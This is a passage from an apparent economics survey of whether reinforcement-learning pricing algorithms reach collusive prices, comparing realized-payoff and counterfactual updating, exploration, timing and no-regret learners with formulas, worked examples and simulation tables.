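Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, find the same cause in bandit learners, a different family of algorithms that estimate each action's value as the plain average of its past payoffs. They study these learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and use "synchronicity" to mean how often both players choose the same action in the same round. When both players run the same deterministic algorithm, they make the same choices throughout and always end up cooperating. A small asymmetry, such as a different rule for breaking ties, may not prevent this. Persistent random exploration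 does prevent it in the long run, but that result doesn't carry over directly to Q-learners with a fixed α, because they gradually forget old profits instead of averaging over the whole history.

### Relative learning rates

The cycle requires both correlated choices and an algorithm that revises some estimates much more often than others. Correlation alone isn't enough, since firms with counterfactual updating can also make correlated choices and still end up at 0.5. Banchio and Mantegazza measure the difference in revision with the relative learning rate of an action, which is the speed at which the algorithm revises that action's estimate, divided by the sum of the speeds for all actions.

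Suppose an algorithm has two prices to choose from and explores with probability ε, picking each price with equal probability when it does. The greedy price then has a relative learning rate of 1 − ε/2, and the other price has a rate of ε/2. At ε = 0.1, the rates are 0.95 and 0.05, so the algorithm updates its estimate for the greedy price 19 times as often as its estimate for the other price. Without exploration, the rates are 1 and 0. With counterfactual updating, both rates are one half, regardless of how often the algorithm charges each price.

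To analyze the cycle mathematically, Banchio and Mantegazza use a continuous-time approximation. They imagine that the firms set prices more and more often, and that each revision shrinks in proportion. Over any short stretch of time there are then a great many tiny revisions, and their random parts average out. In the limit, the estimates follow a smooth path whose slope is the average revision. Applied to the two-price market with β = 0, and for as long as both firms prefer the high price, the slopes are:

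slope of W(2) = α(1 − ε/2) · [(1 − ε/2)·1 − W(2)]

slope of W(0.5) = α(ε/2) · [(1 − ε/2)·1.25 + (ε/2)·0.625 − W(0.5)]

The bracket in each line is the average profit from that price, given how often the rival charges 2 or 0.5, minus the current estimate. The factor in front is the speed of learning. Once both firms prefer the low price, the two speeds swap, so the estimate for 0.5 adjusts quickly to the poor profits of a price war while the estimate for 2 barely changes.

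Learning pushes the firms toward whichever price they don't currently prefer. In continuous time the cycle therefore shrinks to a single point, where each firm's estimates for the two prices are equal and it divides its time between them. Banchio and Mantegazza show that some range of unequal learning rates produces such a point in any prisoner's dilemma, for a broad family of algorithms that includes Q-learning. They also prove that equal rates lead an algorithm to the dominant action if there is one. The problem therefore comes from unequal rates, and infrequent exploration is one way to produce them.

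### How much exploration coupling can survive

Banchio and Mantegazza calculate the limit for one family of prisoner's dilemmas. Two players have $2 each and decide whether to put it into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally, whether or not they contributed. If both contribute, each gets 2g. If neither does, each gets 2. If only one contributes, that player gets g and the other gets 2 + g. Keeping the money always earns a player 2 − g more than contributing, so the temptation to defect shrinks as g rises.

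If both players start with the same estimates, cooperation can survive in the continuous-time model when the exploration rate is below

ε(g) = 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

Above this threshold, the algorithms learn to defect whatever their starting estimates. Below it, those estimates determine whether they learn to defect or reach the cooperative state, in which they cooperate most of the time. At g = 1.8, each player gets 3.6 if both contribute, a lone defector gets 3.8, and the threshold is about 0.67. An algorithm would therefore have to choose at random in about two thirds of all periods to be sure of learning to defect. Experiments with Q-learning typically use a rate of 0.1 or less. At a rate of 0.1 and g = 1.8, the formula of Banchio and Mantegazza implies that players in the cooperative state estimate cooperation to be the better action about 99% of the time. At g = 1.2, where a lone defector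 gains more, the threshold is only 0.18.

Coupling can be rare even where the threshold allows it. Conjeaud simulated the same game with ordinary Q-learners, for many values of g and of each player's exploration rate. He detected no coupling for g below 1.4, although at g = 1.3 the formula allows it for exploration rates up to about 0.27. He suggests that his detection method may be partly responsible, but concludes that coupling is at best very rare in that range. Even at g = 1.7 and ε = 0.1, an exploration rate far below the threshold, some of his 1,000 runs ended with the high estimates typical of coupling, while in the others the algorithms had learned to defect.

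His simulations do support the mechanism itself, including in cases the formula doesn't cover. Coupling still occurs when the players explore at different rates, though less often if the rates are far apart. The player who explores more learns sooner that defection is more profitable, and exploits its rival until the rival's estimated payoff from cooperation collapses. The range of exploration rates that permit coupling widens as g rises above 1.4, as the theory predicts.

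The cooperative state may not be permanent. In the continuous-time model, the algorithms can remain there forever, but Xu and Zhao, who analyze revisions of ordinary size, argue that cooperation eventually breaks down if exploration continues.

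## Do more exploration or more time bring the high prices down?

Realized-payoff updating leads to high prices because the algorithms keep wrong estimates for prices they seldom charge. The obvious fix is to make them charge those prices more often. A firm could do this by adding random trials to any realized-payoff algorithm, since the trials require no knowledge of demand or of the rival's price. If random trials lowered prices enough, counterfactuals would be mostly unnecessary.

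### Adding random trials

Asker and colleagues tested the effect of more exploration in their two-firm Bertrand market, with β = 0. For the first 10,000 periods, about twice as long as the baseline algorithms needed to settle, each algorithm sometimes drew a price at random from the whole grid. It did so in period k with probability 1/k^(1/θ), so exploration faded over time, and a higher θ made it fade more slowly. After period 10,000 the random draws stopped, and the algorithms continued until their prices stopped changing. The table shows five of the ten values of θ, with 100 runs for each. The number of random choices is approximate and comes from the formula.

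| θ | Chance of a random price in period 10,000 | Random choices per firm | Fewest times any price was charged | Median final price | Middle half of runs | Lowest final price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 10 | 14 | 8.03 | 7.07–9.24 | 5.36 |
| 2 | 1% | 200 | 17 | 7.68 | 6.42–8.89 | 3.04 |
| 4 | 10% | 1,330 | 24 | 6.27 | 4.25–7.98 | 2.73 |
| 7 | 27% | 3,130 | 37 | 4.65 | 3.44–6.87 | 2.13 |
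| 10 | 40% | 4,420 | 48 | 4.15 | 3.34–6.06 | 2.13 |

More exploration lowered the median price from 8.34 with none to 4.15 with the most, and the profit index from about 0.79 to 0.26. But at 4.15 each firm still earns more than 16 times the competitive profit, and at every value of θ some runs ended at the monopoly price of 10. The effect also shrinks as exploration increases. Raising θ from 4 to 7 adds about 1,800 random choices and lowers the median by 1.62, while the next 1,300 lower it by only 0.50.

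*Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2021) attributes the difference between Asker and colleagues' algorithms and earlier ones to how they explore, which is either random or mechanical. Inflated starting estimates cause the mechanical kind. The table partly supports this explanation, since random trials cut the median price in half. But the starting estimates can't explain the high prices that remain, because at θ = 10 the algorithms charged every price often enough to remove nearly all of the estimates' influence.

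Exploration on this scale would be expensive and slow in a live market. Against a rival that charges 8, a random draw from the grid earns about 1.6 on average, compared with 3 for matching the rival, and one draw in five is a price below cost. A firm that changed its price once a day would need 27 years to get through 10,000 periods. Algorithms with memory often need millions of periods, and even at 30 seconds per period, a million periods last about a year. Asker and colleagues find it implausible that a firm would leave a program unsupervised for that long, and they are skeptical that random trials are a practical solution.

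### Experimenting at the same time

Lambin (2024) argues in *Less than meets the eye* that prices stay high after many trials because both firms experiment at once, which makes the results of the trials misleading. Each firm learns what a price earns against a rival that is also trying out prices, and this can differ a lot from what the price earns once both firms make only greedy choices.

His model simplifies learning into a phase of pure exploration followed by a phase with no exploration. The Bertrand market of Asker and colleagues can illustrate this. If the rival draws its price at random from the grid, a price p wins the market with a probability of about (10 − p)/10, so it earns about (p − 2)(10 − p)/10 on average. A price of 6 earns the most, 1.6, while the competitive price of 2.13 earns only 0.10.

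Now suppose both firms stop experimenting, with estimates equal to these averages. Both charge 6, share the market, and earn 2 each. No other estimate is above 1.6, so both conditions for a rest point hold and the firms stay at 6. Either could earn 3.90 by charging 5.90, but both estimate that this price earns 1.6, which was correct while the rival chose at random. (With α = 0.1, actual estimates would scatter around the averages, so final prices would vary.)

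In this example, the firms try every price an unlimited number of times and still end up far above the competitive price. The number of trials therefore matters less than what the rival was doing during them. The same problem probably affects the θ = 10 runs, where the rival was choosing at random in at least 40% of the exploration periods. A price of 6 would have earned about 0.64 on average from those random choices alone, about ten times the competitive profit.

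Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion in simulations of firms that operate batteries in an electricity market. They find that seemingly collusive outcomes could come from imperfect exploration rather than excessive sophistication. They also conclude that a regulator could improve matters by requiring decentralized learning or intervening while the algorithms learn. Better algorithms may also undermine these outcomes, since Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, in *Collusion by mistake*, find in simulations that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit Q-learners that appear to collude.

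### If exploration never stops

In all of these cases, exploration ends or fades. Xu and Zhao study two memoryless Q-learners that keep exploring forever at a low, constant rate. The class of games they consider includes the prisoner's dilemma, Bertrand competition on a fine price grid, and several kinds of auction. In these games, both players gain if they move together to a higher action, but a player can always gain more by undercutting, and the player who is undercut gets the lowest payoff.

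Algorithms that keep exploring never settle completely, but in the long run they spend a fixed share of their time at each combination of estimates. A combination is stochastically stable if its share stays above zero as the exploration rate ε shrinks toward zero. Xu and Zhao prove that only one combination is stochastically stable, and that both firms charge the competitive price there. So if exploration is rare and the algorithms run long enough, high prices almost disappear.

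The proof compares how hard it is to leave different rest points. One random choice by one firm can be enough to leave any rest point with a high price, but leaving the competitive one requires both firms to choose at random in the same period. At ε = 0.001, at least one firm chooses at random about once every 500 periods, and both do so together about once every million.

It is harder to show that the firms reach the competitive price at all, because price wars tend to end with both firms jumping back to higher prices. Xu and Zhao solve this by tracking the algorithms' estimates instead of the prices. While an algorithm makes greedy choices, it abandons a price only when its estimate for that price falls below its estimate for another, so each price war lowers the estimate for some low price. Prices cycle, but the inflated estimates that interrupt the undercutting gradually fall. Eventually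 one firm's estimates for every price except the competitive one are so low that it stays at the competitive price, and its rival follows.

The theorem doesn't cover every kind of exploration. Under Boltzmann exploration, an algorithm tries an action less often the lower the action's estimated payoff, so it rarely tries actions whose payoffs it wrongly estimates to be low. Xu and Zhao cite Arthur Dolgopolov's proof that, with this kind of exploration, cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is stochastically stable under certain conditions.

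The theorem also doesn't conflict with the table above, because it concerns algorithms that explore rarely and never stop, while Asker and colleagues let their algorithms explore often and then stopped them.

### Why it takes so long

Reaching the competitive outcome can take a very long time. Xu and Zhao simulated a market with 100 prices and found that this time grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor β rises. They attribute this to a second effect of exploration, which works against the first.

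Suppose two firms charge 8 and earn 3 each, and β is 0.9. Each firm's estimate for 8 settles at 30. Earlier price wars have lowered one firm's estimate for 2.13 to 5, and the firm now tries that price at random. It wins the market but earns only 0.13. The update adds to this profit β times the firm's highest estimate, 0.9 × 30 = 27, on the assumption that the firm will return to its best price. With α = 0.1, the estimate for 2.13 rises from 5 to 7.2, although winning the market at that price forever would be worth only 1.3. Further price wars then have to lower the estimate again.

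Random trials of profitable undercuts therefore move the firms toward the competitive price, while trials of unprofitable low prices move them away from it. Xu and Zhao model this as a random walk. The firms start L steps from the competitive outcome, and each random choice takes them one step closer with probability p, one step back with probability q, or leaves them where they are. The expected number of random choices before they arrive is

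L/(p − q) + q/(p − q)² · [(q/p)^L − 1]

If L = 50, p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, the firms need about 480 random choices. If p and q are swapped, the firms need about 19 billion. A higher β is harmful because it makes the walk longer and backward steps more likely.

Xu and Zhao fitted L, p and q to simulated convergence times rather than deriving them from the learning rule, so the random walk is a summary of the dynamics, not a proof. It still predicts convergence times well for settings they left out of the fit. It also accounts for an odd effect of the learning rate, α. At β = 0.75, lowering α first lengthens the time to convergence, then shortens it sharply, and then lengthens it again.

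More direct evidence comes from simulations that restrict exploration. If at least one firm never tries unprofitable prices, forward steps outnumber backward steps and the market reaches the competitive price in a reasonable time. A firm could try only prices that would earn more than its current one, but identifying those prices requires much the same information as counterfactual updating. Alternatively, one firm could stop exploring altogether, which requires no information. This can happen naturally when a new firm enters a market where the incumbent has finished experimenting. Xu and Zhao report that Lambin simulated such a case and found that prices became competitive.

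### The dispute over the continuous-time model

Xu and Zhao keep the size of the revisions fixed and let exploration become rare, while Banchio and Mantegazza's continuous-time model keeps the exploration rate fixed and lets each revision become tiny. Because the two analyses take different limits, their results don't necessarily contradict each other, even though they seem to.

Xu and Zhao compared the continuous-time predictions with simulations of the contribution game, where a larger g makes defection less tempting. They agree that the predictions match well at Banchio and Mantegazza's own settings. Away from those settings, they found three discrepancies:

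- When exploration falls from 0.1 to 0.00001, the model predicts more cooperation, over a wider range of g. In the simulations cooperation fell for g up to 1.6, and it appeared only from about 1.6 upward.
- The model predicts that β has no effect on the amount of cooperation. Lowering β from 0.99 to 0.01 reduced it substantially for g up to 1.6.
- A smaller α should bring the simulations closer to the model. With exploration at 0.00001, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.005 moved them further away, and cooperation then required a g of about 1.8 or more.

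Xu and Zhao attribute the gap to averaging. In the continuous-time model, two players who start with the same estimates always receive the same average revision, so their estimates stay identical. Actual revisions depend on which player happened to experiment, so the estimates diverge. Once they differ enough, both players defect and rarely return to cooperation. With α = 0.005, the simulations eventually reached mutual defection even at g = 1.87, where defecting alone raises a player's payoff from 3.74 to 3.87.

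The first two discrepancies are good evidence that the continuous-time formula is unreliable at ordinary learning rates. The third is weaker evidence because the α of 0.005 in that test is still 500 times the exploration rate, which gives the algorithms ample time to adjust between random choices. The averaging may need a much smaller α to be accurate.

Banchio and Mantegazza use a model to show that coupling is a real mechanism and can persist when revisions are small relative to the rate of exploration. Xu and Zhao show that it can't last indefinitely if revisions have a fixed size and exploration is rare but never stops. For a firm or a regulator, how long coupling lasts matters more than whether it eventually ends, and at high discount factors it can last longer than any market does.

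### Would firms choose to explore enough?

So far the researchers have set the exploration rates. Conjeaud lets two firms each choose a fixed rate before their Q-learners start to play. Each firm cares only about its long-run average profit.

If one firm explores and its rival is always greedy, both algorithms learn that the competitive price is best. The greedy firm then charges it forever. The exploring firm keeps making random choices, each of which costs it money and benefits its rival, so it ends up with less than the competitive profit and the greedy firm with more. If neither explores, both expect more than the competitive profit, so neither gains by being the only one to explore.

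It follows that both firms earn more than the competitive profit in every equilibrium in exploration rates. A firm that earned the competitive profit or less against an exploring rival could switch to a greedy algorithm and earn more. The proof covers equilibria in which firms don't randomize their choice of rate.

Firms may still choose to explore a lot. In a simulated market with differentiated products and 15 prices, Conjeaud found a second equilibrium, in which both firms explore more than would maximize their joint profit. Each explores more to try to exploit the other, which lowers profits, but not to the competitive level. In an extended prisoner's dilemma, equilibrium profits fell further as the number of players grew, probably because each player's exploration then harms overall cooperation less.

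The firms in this model can change only the exploration rate, and they ignore whatever they lose while learning. Counting those losses would probably make exploration even less attractive.

### Changing prices at different times

Changing when firms set prices may lower prices more than extra exploration does. In the experiments above, both firms set new prices in the same period. Conjeaud and colleagues had firms reprice at random moments and varied q, the probability that both reprice at once. In this test, the algorithms had no memory and chose among 20 prices for differentiated products.

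High prices nearly vanished when the firms repriced independently (q = 0), and profits were close to the competitive level. The profit index rose with q. More exploration lowered the index at first, but very frequent exploration raised it again because the randomly chosen prices were often high.

Timing matters because spontaneous coupling tends to fail when one firm returns to the high price before its rival, which always happens when the firms reprice at independent times. Conjeaud and colleagues tested this with two prices. They had the firms reprice together 100,000 times, then switched them to independent timing. The cycles of high and low prices stopped, the payoff estimates fell, and both firms charged the low price most of the time.

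This result applies to algorithms that keep exploring. Greedy algorithms that have locked in on a shared price would keep charging it whatever the timing, because each would still earn the same profit at every revision. Independent timing might make lock-in less likely, but these simulations don't test that.

How much protection this offers depends on the market. Online shops have little reason to reprice at the same moment, unless their software monitors a rival's website and responds to each change immediately. Bidders in a repeated auction have to bid at the same time. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day.

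## Why does counterfactual updating lead to competitive prices?

Under realized-payoff updating, exploration and staggered timing lower prices only in some conditions. Counterfactual updating does not require either to lower prices. In the two-firm Bertrand market, it brought prices down to the competitive level in every run with no random trials.

Counterfactual updating led to the low price in the two-price market because that price earned more whatever the rival charged. Most pricing games have no such dominant price. The best reply to 8.89 is 8.79, the best reply to 8.79 is 8.69, and so on down the grid, so a proof has to account for how the two firms react to each other.

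### Where prices can settle

Asker and colleagues prove that if β = 0, two algorithms with counterfactual updating can come to rest only at a Nash equilibrium of the one-period game. Suppose the rival charges r in every period, and write π(p, r) for the profit that price p earns against r. Each revision closes a fraction α of the gap between W(p) and π(p, r), for every p on the grid. After n periods,

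W(p) = π(p, r) + (1−α)ⁿ · [starting estimate − π(p, r)]

The second term shrinks to zero, so every estimate in the table converges to the true profit against r. If the firm's price is not a best reply to r, the best reply eventually has a higher estimate and the firm switches to it. Two prices can therefore last forever only if each is a best reply to the other, which makes them a Nash equilibrium.

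With counterfactual updating, an algorithm quickly learns that undercutting a high price is more profitable than matching it. Suppose two firms share the market at a price of 8.89 and each earns 3.45. Even if a firm's estimate of its profit at 8.79 starts at zero, it rises toward the 6.79 the firm would earn by undercutting, and it exceeds 3.45 after seven periods.

Firms that reach equilibrium prices also stay there. At equilibrium, each firm's price has both the highest estimate in its table and the highest profit against the rival's price. Every price's new estimate is a weighted average of its old estimate and its profit against the rival's price, so the equilibrium price keeps the highest estimate.

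The proof holds for any starting estimates, any profit function and any α strictly between 0 and 1. It also covers algorithms with memory if β = 0. The same reasoning applies to more than two firms if r stands for the prices of all the rivals.

It also helps explain why a pair with one algorithm of each kind ended at a price of 2.13. If the realized-payoff firm keeps its price above 2.13, the counterfactual firm learns to undercut it. The realized-payoff firm then sells nothing, and its estimate of that price's payoff falls until it tries another price. It can settle only at a price that the counterfactual firm has no reason to undercut.

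However, the proof shows where prices can settle but doesn't establish that they will. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, has no equilibrium in which each player sticks to one action, so two of these algorithms playing it would keep changing actions forever. Even in a game that has such an equilibrium, the algorithms might in principle circle around it without reaching it.

### Why prices do settle

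Xu and Zhao rule out such cycles for their Bertrand-style games, where a firm that is undercut gets the lowest payoff and the unique equilibrium is at the lowest price on the grid. They prove that only the competitive state is recurrent, meaning that the process keeps returning to it. A state is the full content of both tables. The firms therefore reach the competitive price from any starting estimates, without exploration.

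A simplified version of the argument starts at the top of the grid. Call the highest price h, so neither firm ever charges more than h. There are two possibilities for the rival:

- The rival charges h again and again. In those periods, a suitable undercut earns more than h. In all other periods the rival is cheaper than h, so h sells nothing and the undercut does at least as well. The estimate for the undercut eventually passes the estimate for h and stays above it.
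- The rival stops charging h at some point. From then on h sells nothing, while the lowest price on the grid always makes a sale, so the estimate for the lowest price passes the estimate for h.

Either way, both firms stop charging h permanently. The next price down is now the highest that either firm charges, and the same argument applies to it. This continues until only the lowest price is left.

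The original simulation does not quite meet these assumptions, because its grid includes prices below cost and has two competitive prices, but the reasoning still works with a small change. The lowest price on the grid always sells at a loss, so both firms abandon it, then the next one, and so on up to cost. From the top, the firms abandon every price down to and including 2.23. At 2.13, undercutting no longer raises profit, so 2.03 and 2.13 remain. All of the simulated runs ended at one of these prices.

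### Why the discount factor makes no difference here

Xu and Zhao allow any β below 1, as long as the algorithms have no memory. This may seem surprising, since concern for future profit is what normally makes collusion possible. Their updating rule, applied to every price p, is

W(p) ← α·[π(p, r) + β·M] + (1−α)·W(p)

where M is the highest estimate in the table. The term β·M is the same for every price. For any two prices p and s, it cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other:

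new gap = α·[π(p, r) − π(s, r)] + (1−α)·old gap

β does not appear in this formula, and the greedy choice depends only on the gaps. Two firms with β = 0.95 therefore charge exactly the same sequence of prices as two firms with β = 0, if their estimates start with the same gaps and they break ties in the same way. A high β raises all the numbers in the table without changing their order.

Realized-payoff updating adds the future term only to the estimate for the price the firm charged, so the term does not cancel. Random trials could therefore inflate the estimates for low prices.

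### Repeated removal of dominated prices

In many markets the more expensive firm keeps some of its customers, so Xu and Zhao's assumptions do not hold. Banchio and Mantegazza have a result that applies to some of these markets. They had shown that an algorithm that revises all its estimates at the same speed learns the dominant action if there is one, even if its rivals use other algorithms. They extend this to games without a dominant action by using a standard procedure from game theory, the repeated removal of dominated actions:

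1. For each player, remove every action that some other single action beats against everything the rivals can still do.
2. Repeat the step in the smaller game that remains, and stop when there is nothing left to remove.

The second round can remove actions that survived the first, because an action may be worth choosing only against rival actions that the first round removed.

For example, suppose two firms sell differentiated products, have no costs, and choose whole-number prices from 1 to 4. A firm sells 8 − 3 × (its own price) + 2 × (its rival's price) units, or nothing if that number is negative. The table shows its profit.

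| A firm's own price | Rival charges 1 | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 3 | Rival charges 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 16 |

Each firm earns 16 when both charge the monopoly price of 4, and 12 when both charge the competitive price of 2. A price of 2 earns more than 1 or 4 whatever the rival charges, so the first round eliminates 1 and 4. A price of 3 remains because it is the best reply to 4. In the second round, the rival can charge only 2 or 3, and 2 earns more than 3 against either, so only the competitive price remains.

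Counterfactual updating removes the prices in the same order. In every period, the calculated profit from charging 2 is at least 4 higher than the profit from charging 4, so the estimate for 2 eventually passes the estimate for 4 and stays above it. The estimate for 2 also passes the estimate for 1. Once both firms charge only 2 or 3, the estimate for 2 gains on the estimate for 3 in every period. Earlier periods in which the rival charged 4 still count in favor of 3, but with α = 0.1 their weight falls by a tenth every period.

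Banchio and Mantegazza prove, in their continuous-time model, that algorithms with equal learning speeds end up choosing only actions that survive this procedure. They assume that the algorithms explore, but rarely enough that random choices don't change which of two actions earns more. The continuous-time model was unreliable for predicting how long cooperation lasts under realized-payoff updating, but that matters less here because the argument about gaps in the example works for revisions of ordinary size.

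The theorem predicts prices more precisely when fewer prices survive repeated removal. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) show that for two identical firms facing logit demand, which many of the pricing simulations use, repeated removal eliminates every price more than two grid steps from the competitive one.

With identical goods, strict removal eliminates only the prices below cost. For example, 9.90 doesn't beat 10 against every price the rival can charge, because both earn nothing if the rival charges 5. Banchio and Mantegazza nevertheless apply their theorem to the original market and conclude that the algorithms learn to charge 2.03 or 2.13. This matches the simulations, but the theorem alone doesn't establish it. Something also has to break the ties between prices that sell nothing, such as exploration or the argument that starts from the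 top of the grid.

### Older models of learning

Game theorists studied similar processes long before pricing algorithms became a concern. In best-response dynamics, each player chooses the best reply to the rival's previous action. In fictitious play, each player chooses the best reply to all of the rival's past actions, weighting each period equally.

Counterfactual updating with β = 0 lies between best-response dynamics and fictitious play. Apart from the fading influence of the starting estimates, W(p) is the average profit that p would have earned against the rival's past prices, with more weight on recent ones. The greedy choice is therefore the best reply to those past prices, weighted in the same way. If α = 1, only the last period counts, which gives best-response dynamics. If α = 1/t in period t, every period counts equally, which gives fictitious play. With a fixed α of 0.1, the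 last seven periods carry about half the weight.

This explains the mistimed moves in the counterfactual run that Asker and colleagues trace. After the rival raised its price to 3.84 in period 10, firm 1 could have charged 3.74 and still won every customer. It stayed at 2.94 until period 15 because its estimates still reflected the rival's earlier price of 3.14. Firm 1 then raised its price to 3.24 just before the rival returned to 3.14, and was back at 2.94 by period 17.

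The competitive price of 2.13 is 19 grid steps below firm 1's opening price of 4.05. Two firms that both started at 4.05 and always replied to each other's last price would have reached 2.13 in 19 periods, but this run took about 70. Averaging over past prices slowed the fall without changing the final price.

In 1991, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied a broad class of such processes, called adaptive learning, in which players eventually choose near-best replies to some distribution of their rivals' past actions. Asker and colleagues note that this would lead to the Nash equilibrium in a Bertrand game under standard conditions, but they consider their own learning rules very different. Their algorithms store a value for each price rather than beliefs about the rival. This difference is real for realized-payoff updating, but for counterfactual updating with β = 0 it seems to be mostly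 a difference in what is stored, since the stored values lead to the same choices as a weighted record of the rival's prices would.

Newer proofs cover many learning rules at once. Nisan and Zerah call a learner domination-avoiding if, in the long run, it almost never chooses an action that some other action has beaten in nearly every past period. They prove that when all players learn this way, the share of periods in which they choose removable actions falls to zero. Fictitious play is domination-avoiding, and counterfactual updating with β = 0 should be too, because an action that has just been the worse choice many times in a row can't have the highest estimate. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) has a related result for learners that avoid actions with a poor average record. In symmetric Bertrand games with identical goods, linear demand or logit demand,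 these learners' prices end up close to the equilibrium.

These are long-run results, but simulations suggest that buyers wouldn't have to wait years for competitive prices. The original counterfactual runs settled quickly, and *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) also reports convergence in a reasonable time for average-based learners in a Bertrand market.

### What the proofs depend on

In all of these arguments, the algorithms hold the rival's price fixed when they calculate what another price would have earned. A firm pricing at 8.89 learns that undercutting would have earned more, but not that its rival would soon cut its price too. Both firms act on correct calculations and end up with 0.065 each instead of 3.45. The competitive result therefore depends on the algorithms ignoring how the rival will respond.

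This can change if the algorithm has memory and β is positive. The price a firm charges today then determines which row of the table it uses tomorrow, so the future term differs between prices and no longer cancels. A price cut that leads to a row with low estimates can look unprofitable even if it earns more today.

The calculated profits also have to be correct. If a firm's demand model is wrong, its estimates converge to the profits the model predicts, and the firms can settle at any prices where no firm predicts a higher profit from changing its price. For example, suppose a firm charges 8.89 and earns 3.45. If its model wrongly predicts that a small price cut would attract no new customers, the firm calculates a profit of 3.39 at 8.79 and stays at 8.89.

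Finally, the game must have only one equilibrium, or equilibria that are nearly the same. In the original market the two equilibria are one grid step apart, so it hardly matters which one the firms reach. In a game with very different equilibria, such as some auctions, the first proof still implies that play can stop only at an equilibrium, but it doesn't determine which one. Some may be much worse for buyers or sellers than others.

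## Is the cause missing information or the way the algorithm uses it?

Switching from realized-payoff to counterfactual updating means the algorithm uses more information in each period and revises all of its payoff estimates equally often. The original experiments can't show which change lowers prices, because each algorithm in them has either both features or neither. Other learning algorithms separate the two features. Some use the profit that every price would have earned and can still keep prices high, while others use only their own realized profit and end up near the competitive price.

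### External regret

Computer scientists often judge a learning algorithm by its regret. External regret compares the firm's profit with what the best single price would have earned, holding the rival's past prices fixed. If the firm charged p_t in period t and its rival charged r_t, the average external regret over T periods is

(1/T) · [max over p of Σ π(p, r_t) − Σ π(p_t, r_t)]

where both sums run over all T periods. An algorithm has vanishing regret if this average falls to zero or below as T grows, whatever the rival does.

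A standard algorithm with this property is exponential weights, also known as multiplicative weights or Hedge. After each period, it uses full feedback to add up what every price would have earned so far. It then chooses the next price at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with that price's total. Hartline shows that with k prices and profits between 0 and h, its average regret after n periods is at most 2h·√(ln k / n) if the designer tunes the learning rate to n.

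Counterfactual updating has no such guarantee. Hartline proves that every deterministic algorithm has lasting regret in the worst case, because an opponent who can predict its next action can make that action earn nothing while its other actions would have earned something. Counterfactual updating still led to competitive prices in the original market, so an algorithm doesn't need vanishing regret to price competitively.

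### High prices without regret

Vanishing regret doesn't guarantee competitive prices either. Suppose both firms in the original Bertrand market charge 4, 4, 6 and 10 in successive periods, then repeat the cycle. Each earns an average of 2 per period. The table shows what a firm would have earned by charging one fixed price instead, with price steps of 0.10.

| Price charged | Profit when the rival charges 4 (two periods in four) | Profit when the rival charges 6 | Profit when the rival charges 10 | Average per period |
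|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3.90 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Always 5.90 | 0 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 1.95 |
| Always 9.90 | 0 | 0 | 7.90 | 1.98 |
| Same as the rival | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 |

No fixed price earns more than 2, so neither firm has any external regret. A fixed price of 9.90 wins the market only when the rival charges 10, and 3.90 wins it every time but at a small margin. Yet the average price is 6, and the profit index is about 0.49. Either firm could gain a lot by undercutting each of its rival's prices as it came up, but external regret measures only the gain from switching to a fixed price.

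Nadav and Piliouras (2010), in *No regret learning in oligopolies*, proved that firms without regret can sustain a wide range of positive average profits in Bertrand competition, but found that Cournot markets converge to the Nash equilibrium under natural assumptions. Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, extended the Bertrand result to every demand curve along which sales never rise with price. They also calculated that two firms with equal costs can each earn at most about 1/e, or 37%, of a monopolist's profit. In the original market that is about 2.94 per firm, compared with 4 for a perfect cartel. The maximum profit shrinks exponentially as firms are added, and in their calculations it was negligible beyond five firms.

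Nisan and Zerah prove a similar result for logit demand in a market where customers always buy from one of the two firms. In their simplest case there are no costs, the competitive price is 2, and the monopoly price is infinite. Both firms charge a high price L most of the time and occasionally a far higher price H. They charge L in a fraction H/(L + H) of periods, so that the two prices contribute equally to profit.

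If L = 3 and H = 30, for example, the firms charge 3 in ten periods out of eleven and 30 in the other. Each earns about 2.73 on average, compared with 1 at the competitive price. The best fixed price against this rival is about 26.75, which earns about 2.34, nearly all of it in the periods when the rival charges 30. A fixed price near 3 gives up most of the profit from those periods. The same construction works for any L above the competitive price, so prices can be arbitrarily high. The logit result is more extreme than the one for identical goods because it relies on buyers who will pay any price.

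These theorems establish which outcomes are possible with vanishing regret, but they don't predict what ordinary algorithms will do. Maiti and colleagues show how to build a pair of learners that produces any such pattern. Each learner follows a fixed schedule of prices as long as its rival does the same. If the rival departs from the schedule, the learner switches permanently to a standard no-regret algorithm, so its guarantee holds against any opponent. Two firms are unlikely to arrive at matching schedules by accident, so the example amounts to a cartel agreement written into software that passes the regret test.

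Standard algorithms behaved differently when Nisan and Zerah simulated them in the market from Calvano and colleagues' experiments, with 15 prices and a million periods. Exponential weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds a random amount to each price's total and picks the price with the highest sum, both reached the competitive price. Something other than vanishing regret must therefore explain why these two algorithms price competitively.

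### Swap regret

One candidate is a stricter test. Swap regret asks whether the firm would have earned more by replacing one price with another every time it charged it, while leaving its other choices alone. For a replacement rule φ, which assigns a new price to each old one, it is

(1/T) · max over φ of Σ [π(φ(p_t), r_t) − π(p_t, r_t)]

The cycle of 4, 4, 6 and 10 fails this test. If a firm had charged 9.90 whenever it charged 10, it would have earned 7.90 instead of 4 in those periods, which raises its average profit over the cycle by almost 1 per period. Replacing 4 and 6 with slightly lower prices would also have raised profit.

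Maiti and colleagues prove that if two firms have equal costs and both have vanishing swap regret, neither can earn more in the long run than it would by serving the whole market at a margin of one grid step. That limit would be roughly 0.10 in the original market. *Beating the Best Nash without Regret*, by Ligett and Piliouras, similarly shows that the only correlated equilibrium of a Bertrand duopoly gives both firms zero profit. Learners with vanishing swap regret reach this kind of equilibrium, while firms that only avoid external regret can earn significant profits.

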